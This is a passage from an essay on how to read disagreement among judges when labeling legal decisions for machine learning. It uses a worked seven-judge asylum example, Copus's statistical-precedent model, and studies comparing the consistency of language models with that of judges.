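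Standards of review can also change while the underlying law stays the same. Before March 4, 2026, many judges in six circuits decided afresh whether undisputed facts amounted to persecution. Since then, they have had to defer, although the definition of persecution did not change that day. If deference measured how open the law is, many settled asylum cases in those circuits would have become open on that date.

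Appeal courts can also review an open-ended standard afresh when they want uniformity. "Probable cause", which police need for an arrest or most searches, is at least as open-ended as "excusable neglect". Yet in *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to decide afresh whether the police had it. One reason was that people's constitutional rights should not depend on which trial judge assessed the same facts. *Trial-Court Discretion* likewise puts constitutional rights among the issues on which trial judges should have no discretion. Fresh review therefore doesn't show that a standard has one right answer in every case, because the appeal court may only want trial judges to apply it uniformly.

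The reason for deference can be unclear even when a court says that it would have accepted either outcome. In *Pincay*, the Ninth Circuit said that the trial judge was better placed to assess how diligent the lawyer had been and whether refusing an extension would cause an injustice. Both outcomes may have been lawful, or only one may have been and the appeal judges did not trust themselves to identify it from the file.

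## Telling the three readings apart in a data set

An appeal often does not show whether two judges who disagreed both acted lawfully, but other observations can help. The table shows which reading each observation favors and whether a developer can make that observation with ordinary court data. These data contain one decision per case, along with the judge, the court, the date and some of the facts.

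| Observation | Reading it favors | Possible with ordinary court data? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides the same file differently on another day | Noise | Hardly ever |
| Judges agree once they have more information | Noise | Hardly ever |
| Judges still disagree after discussion | Distribution or open outcome | Rarely |
| Disagreement disappears once the court and date are known | None, because the courts applied different rules | Yes |
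| The judge's identity predicts the outcome | Distribution | Yes, with random assignment |
| Disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of case | Open outcome, weakly | Partly |
| Appeal courts decide afresh and reject one outcome | Noise | Yes, for appealed cases |
| Appeal courts accept opposite outcomes on similar facts | Open outcome | Sometimes |

Repeated decisions by the same judge on the same claim would be especially useful. Suppose every judge on a court would grant a certain claim on 70 percent of days and deny it on the rest. One judge's decisions on two random days would differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent, and two different judges would disagree just as often. If judges instead disagree with each other 42 percent of the time but with themselves only 10 percent, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. Some of those differences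 could still be errors, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

New information can also reveal errors caused by an incomplete file, as when judges who disagreed about a claim all grant it after reading a missing medical report. Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret because some judges may give way to save time. In the sentencing councils, discussion reduced disparity by only about 10 percent, which suggests that simple oversights caused little of the disparity.

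A developer should check the court and date first, because most data sets include them and a circuit split or a change in the law can look like disagreement about the standard.

Where courts assign cases at random, consistent differences between judges' rulings can show that clerical errors and passing moods don't explain all the disagreement. But these differences don't show whether a judge is misreading the standard or using her lawful discretion.

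A developer can compare judges' grant rates for each kind of case to see where disagreement is concentrated. Grant rates might range from 92 to 98 percent for applicants with prison records and torture scars, but from 10 to 80 percent for applicants who received threats by phone. Clerical errors would probably be about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The pattern fits a legal standard that is clear for some cases and leaves others open, but it would also appear if every claim had a right answer that was harder to find in the second group.

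None of these observations could refute the distribution reading, because it doesn't involve judging which decisions are right. But they can show whether the distribution is worth learning. The vote share reflects settled views if judges repeat their own decisions and stand by them after discussion, but it partly reflects moods and hearing schedules if their decisions change from day to day.

### Seven judges and three kinds of label

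The seven judges in Fischman's invented court grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of claims. If they all rank the claims in the same order, their grant rates determine how many judges would grant each claim. The table lists the strongest claims first.

| Share of claims (%) | Judges who would grant | Majority label | Soft label | Set of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Grant | 1 | {grant} |
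| 10 | 6 | Grant | 0.86 | {grant, denial} |
| 5 | 5 | Grant | 0.71 | {grant, denial} |
| 5 | 4 | Grant | 0.57 | {grant, denial} |
| 5 | 3 | Denial | 0.43 | {grant, denial} |
| 15 | 2 | Denial | 0.29 | {grant, denial} |
| 10 | 1 | Denial | 0.14 | {grant, denial} |
| 40 | 0 | Denial | 0 | {denial} |

Under the noise reading, the developer might treat the majority's answer as correct. Thirty percent of claims then get the label "grant", and the 12.9 percent of recorded decisions that go against the majority count as wrong. That percentage matches the court's minimum error rate when no cases are open.

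Soft labels average 32.9 percent, the same as the judges' average grant rate. A developer who instead assumes that no judge errs would conclude that the law requires a grant in 10 percent of cases and a denial in 40 percent, and leaves the other 50 percent open.

Suppose two of the seven judges would grant the claim of the man with the leaflets. A model that has learned the majority labels will predict a denial with near certainty. One that has learned the soft labels will give a grant a probability of 29 percent. A model trained to classify each outcome separately as lawful or unlawful will classify both as lawful. If one of the two judges hears the case and grants the claim, her decision is an error on the first reading, an unsurprising minority judgment on the second and a lawful choice on the third.

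Testing the models on new decisions from this court can't show which reading is right. When the soft-label model is limited to one outcome, it predicts denial for the man, as the majority-label model does, and both match 87.1 percent of all recorded decisions. The soft-label model has a lower log loss, averaging 0.60 on claims like the man's, compared with 1.32 for a model that gives denial a 99 percent probability. But it would have the same advantage if the two judges had plainly misread the statute, because log loss measures how well a model predicts the judges' decisions.

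A new appointment also affects the three kinds of label differently. Suppose the most lenient judge is replaced by one who grants 90 percent of claims and ranks the claims in the same order as her colleagues. The majority labels don't change, but the average soft label rises from 32.9 to 37.1 percent, and the share of open cases rises from 50 to 80 percent.

A developer could guard against this by counting a case as open only if at least two judges favor each outcome. The open share would then be 30 percent before and after the appointment. But a lone judge's view would never count as lawful, however good her reasons.

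### Several treatments for one data set

Disagreement in a real data set usually has several sources, and a single treatment will be wrong for some of them. Suppose that a data set contains 100 claims that resemble the leaflets case, with 30 grants and 70 denials, and that lawyers review every file. They find no problems among the denials, but they sort the grants into four groups:

- Ten came from a circuit with a more generous rule, so the labels are correct and the developer should record the circuit.
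- Two were really denials that a clerk entered wrongly, so the developer should correct the labels.
- In three, the judge overlooked a missed deadline that required a denial. The developer should add the deadline to the facts and change the labels.
- In the other 15, the judge thought that the phone calls justified the man's fear.

Only the last group raises the question of how to read disagreement about the standard. Excluding the ten claims from the other circuit and the three with missed deadlines leaves 87 claims, of which judges granted 15, a grant rate of 17 percent instead of 30.

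The right treatment also depends on the model's purpose. A lawyer who wants to forecast decisions should leave the three grants with overlooked deadlines as they are, since judges will probably overlook deadlines again. A model meant to apply the law should not learn from them. For the remaining 15, someone still has to decide whether a grant was within the acceptable range.

### *Statistical Precedent*

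Most developers can't review every file, but they can use a model to choose which ones to read first. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) proposed that U.S. appeals courts use predictions from their own past decisions to set similar priorities. He defines a lower court decision's "degree of error" as the share of all possible appeal panels that would reverse it after careful review. If a panel reverses a decision that only 10 percent of panels would reverse, its own ruling has a 90 percent degree of error. The "degree of instability" is the share of panels that would disagree with the majority of panels, so it can't exceed 50 percent.

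Copus therefore treats a panel that departs from nearly all the others as probably wrong, and an even split among panels as a sign that the law needs development. Both patterns are reasonable grounds for re-examining the cases, but neither establishes what the law requires.

One researcher trained a model on 16,357 civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 1996 to 2010 and tested it on 1,890 from 2011 and 2012. The model used details such as the subject of the case, the trial judge, the winner in the trial court and the type of lawyer on each side, but not the arguments. On average, its predicted reversal rates were close to the actual ones.

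Published decisions with a high estimated degree of error drew more dissents and more criticism in later opinions. Of those with an estimate above 70 percent, 29 percent had a dissent, compared with about 17 percent of all published decisions in the data. The court also seemed to consider unstable cases more important, since a case with an estimated instability of 40 percent was about 27 percentage points more likely to produce a published opinion than one with 20 percent.

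Copus considers this strong evidence that the model can find erroneous decisions. It is better evidence that the model can find decisions other judges disagree with, because a dissent is another judge's opinion, not an independent check of whether the decision was wrong. He defends the court's collective judgment as the best available measure of error, partly because many judges together are more likely to be right than a single panel. That argument fails where the judges share a mistake, and he accepts that the model would reproduce that mistake.

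Careless decisions can also distort the model's estimates. Copus notes that court records generally don't show which decisions would have been different if the panel had paid more attention. Suppose 75 percent of panels would reverse a decision after careful review, but each of those panels has a 20 percent chance of carelessly affirming it. The model will estimate the degree of error at 60 percent instead of 75. This is a particular risk for people who appeal without a lawyer, because judges often rely on staff attorneys' recommendations in those cases. If judges have neglected these appeals in the past, the model's recommendations may perpetuate that neglect.

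He therefore suggests giving some randomly chosen cases full attention and asking committees of lawyers and professors to decide some cases again. Those second decisions would also provide some of the independent labels that court records lack.

Copus wants the court to send unusual rulings to judges outside the panel, who could suggest changes or ask for a rehearing, and to publish more opinions in unstable areas of law. The model would not recommend outcomes. A false alarm would take up some of the judges' time, but a developer who automatically changed every flagged label would turn lawful minority decisions into majority ones.

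### The stability of language models

Testing whether a language model repeats its decisions is easy, because the model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarized 500 federal appeals that had divided the judges two to one. Each summary gave the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed. They put each question to three models 20 times, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

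Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. A question counted as conflicting if even one of its 20 answers differed, so individual answers differed less often than these figures might suggest. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more stable.

A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers from the models found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which the law allows only if it is "no more extensive than is necessary". In some answers the restriction met this test, and in others it didn't.

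A model's instability is weak evidence that a case is open, because most of the instability was specific to one model. All three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance. Stability is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. Claude 3.5 answered consistently on nearly 90 percent of the questions, but its answers matched the court's decision only 53 percent of the time.

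The wording of a question also affects models' answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a study in which Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found the models' answers unreliable. In their own tests, Min, Waldon and colleagues found that subtle changes in wording affected models' judgments about how a legal text applies to a set of facts. Even the models that best matched ordinary speakers' judgments predicted them only weakly.

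### Language models compared with judges

In some comparisons, models have been more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 U.S. federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't.

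Sympathy influenced the human judges at the margins, law professor Eric Posner explained in an April 2026 lecture (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). In another experiment, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Because the errors were identifiable, they are good evidence that some of the judges' disagreement was noise. The experiment is weaker evidence about standards, where the rules may not determine an answer.

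Posner also doubts that following the rules so strictly makes a good judge. He said that law students decide in much the same way and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 article on criminal sentencing, reports that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can therefore be more accurate than judges. The article acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that the models must be closer to any plausible one.

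A model can be closer to the average sentence than the judges typically are and still be further from the correct one. Suppose three judges impose 2, 5 and 8 years, and a model recommends 4. The average is 5 years, so the model is 1 year away from it and the judges are 2 years away on average. If the correct sentence is 8 years, however, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of only 3. A model that gave exactly the average sentence could never do worse than the judges' average error.

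### Consistency on a contestable answer

A developer can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) studied models that rate the quality of generated text and found that forcing a model to give the same rating every time reduced its agreement with human raters.

In the seven-judge court, one model might copy the strictest judge perfectly and another the most lenient. The first would grant 10 percent of claims and the second 60 percent, so they would disagree on half of all claims. If those cases are open, both models' answers are lawful. If the majority is always right, the first model wrongly denies 20 percent of claims and the second wrongly grants 30 percent. Because each model always gives the same answer to the same claim, repeating a question would not reveal the disagreement or any errors. The strictest judge hears only a seventh of the court's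 cases, but a model that copied her and replaced the whole bench would apply her threshold to all of them.

Inconsistency isn't harmless even when the law permits either outcome. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's highest court removed a judge for deciding a hard custody case by tossing a coin. Posner thinks the most important thing is that a person be responsible for the choice. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

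Some judges and scholars hope that language models can make rulings more objective by providing evidence of what legal texts mean. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private interests inherently shape these models. If courts relied on one company's model to apply "well-founded fear", an update could change the outcome for every applicant who had received two threatening phone calls, even though the statute and precedents had not changed.
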